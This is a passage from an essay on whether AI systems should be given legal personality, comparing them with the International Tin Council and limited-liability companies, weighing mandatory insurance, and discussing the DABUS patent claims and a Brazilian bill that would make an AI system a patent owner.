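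Governments have used an artificial person in much this way. More than twenty of them belonged to the International Tin Council, which bought tin to keep the price up. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the member governments didn't have to pay the Council's debts, because it was a legal person separate from them. The governments later paid part of the debt in a settlement.

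Companies are legal persons too, and they protect their owners. A shareholder in the kitchenware company normally risks only the price of the shares, even if the company can't pay the customer in full. Most countries accept this, subject to conditions. Companies must publish accounts, directors can be personally liable for some kinds of misconduct, and the law requires insurance for many dangerous activities. A legislature could likewise refuse to register an AI person that had no capital or insurance, and one with ten million pounds of cover would be better able to pay damages than many small companies.

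Insurance is a good answer to the claim that AI personality must leave victims unpaid. It does less to show that anyone needs AI personality, because the legislature could require the system's owner to buy the insurance instead. A court can also question and sometimes punish a company's directors and staff, but an AI person would have nobody in that position unless the law appointed someone, which would effectively make it a company. The European Parliament had dropped the idea by October 2020, when it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

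Bryson and her colleagues' argument doesn't count against Thaler, because he never asked for legal personality for DABUS. Borthakur records that in India he based his claim partly on being the person responsible for the machine's operation and costs. Anyone who makes that claim to a patent office would find it hard to deny a connection to the machine if a customer were injured.

The argument becomes relevant if a legislature accepts the reasoning of the Indian and European patent offices, which refused to accept DABUS as an inventor partly because it has no legal capacity. Lawmakers could then say that an inventor doesn't need legal capacity and give the patent directly to the machine's owner, which would leave liability where it is. Or they could give the machine legal capacity, with the risks that Bryson and her colleagues described. Brazil's Bill 303/2024, which would have made the AI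 system the owner of the patent, was closer to the second option.

Where a machine has no legal personality, an official record naming it as the inventor could easily hurt a company in court, even if the company hoped it would help. If the kitchenware company had told the patent office that its AI system designed the container with no human involvement, the customer's lawyer would ask who had tested the container's wall before the company sold it.
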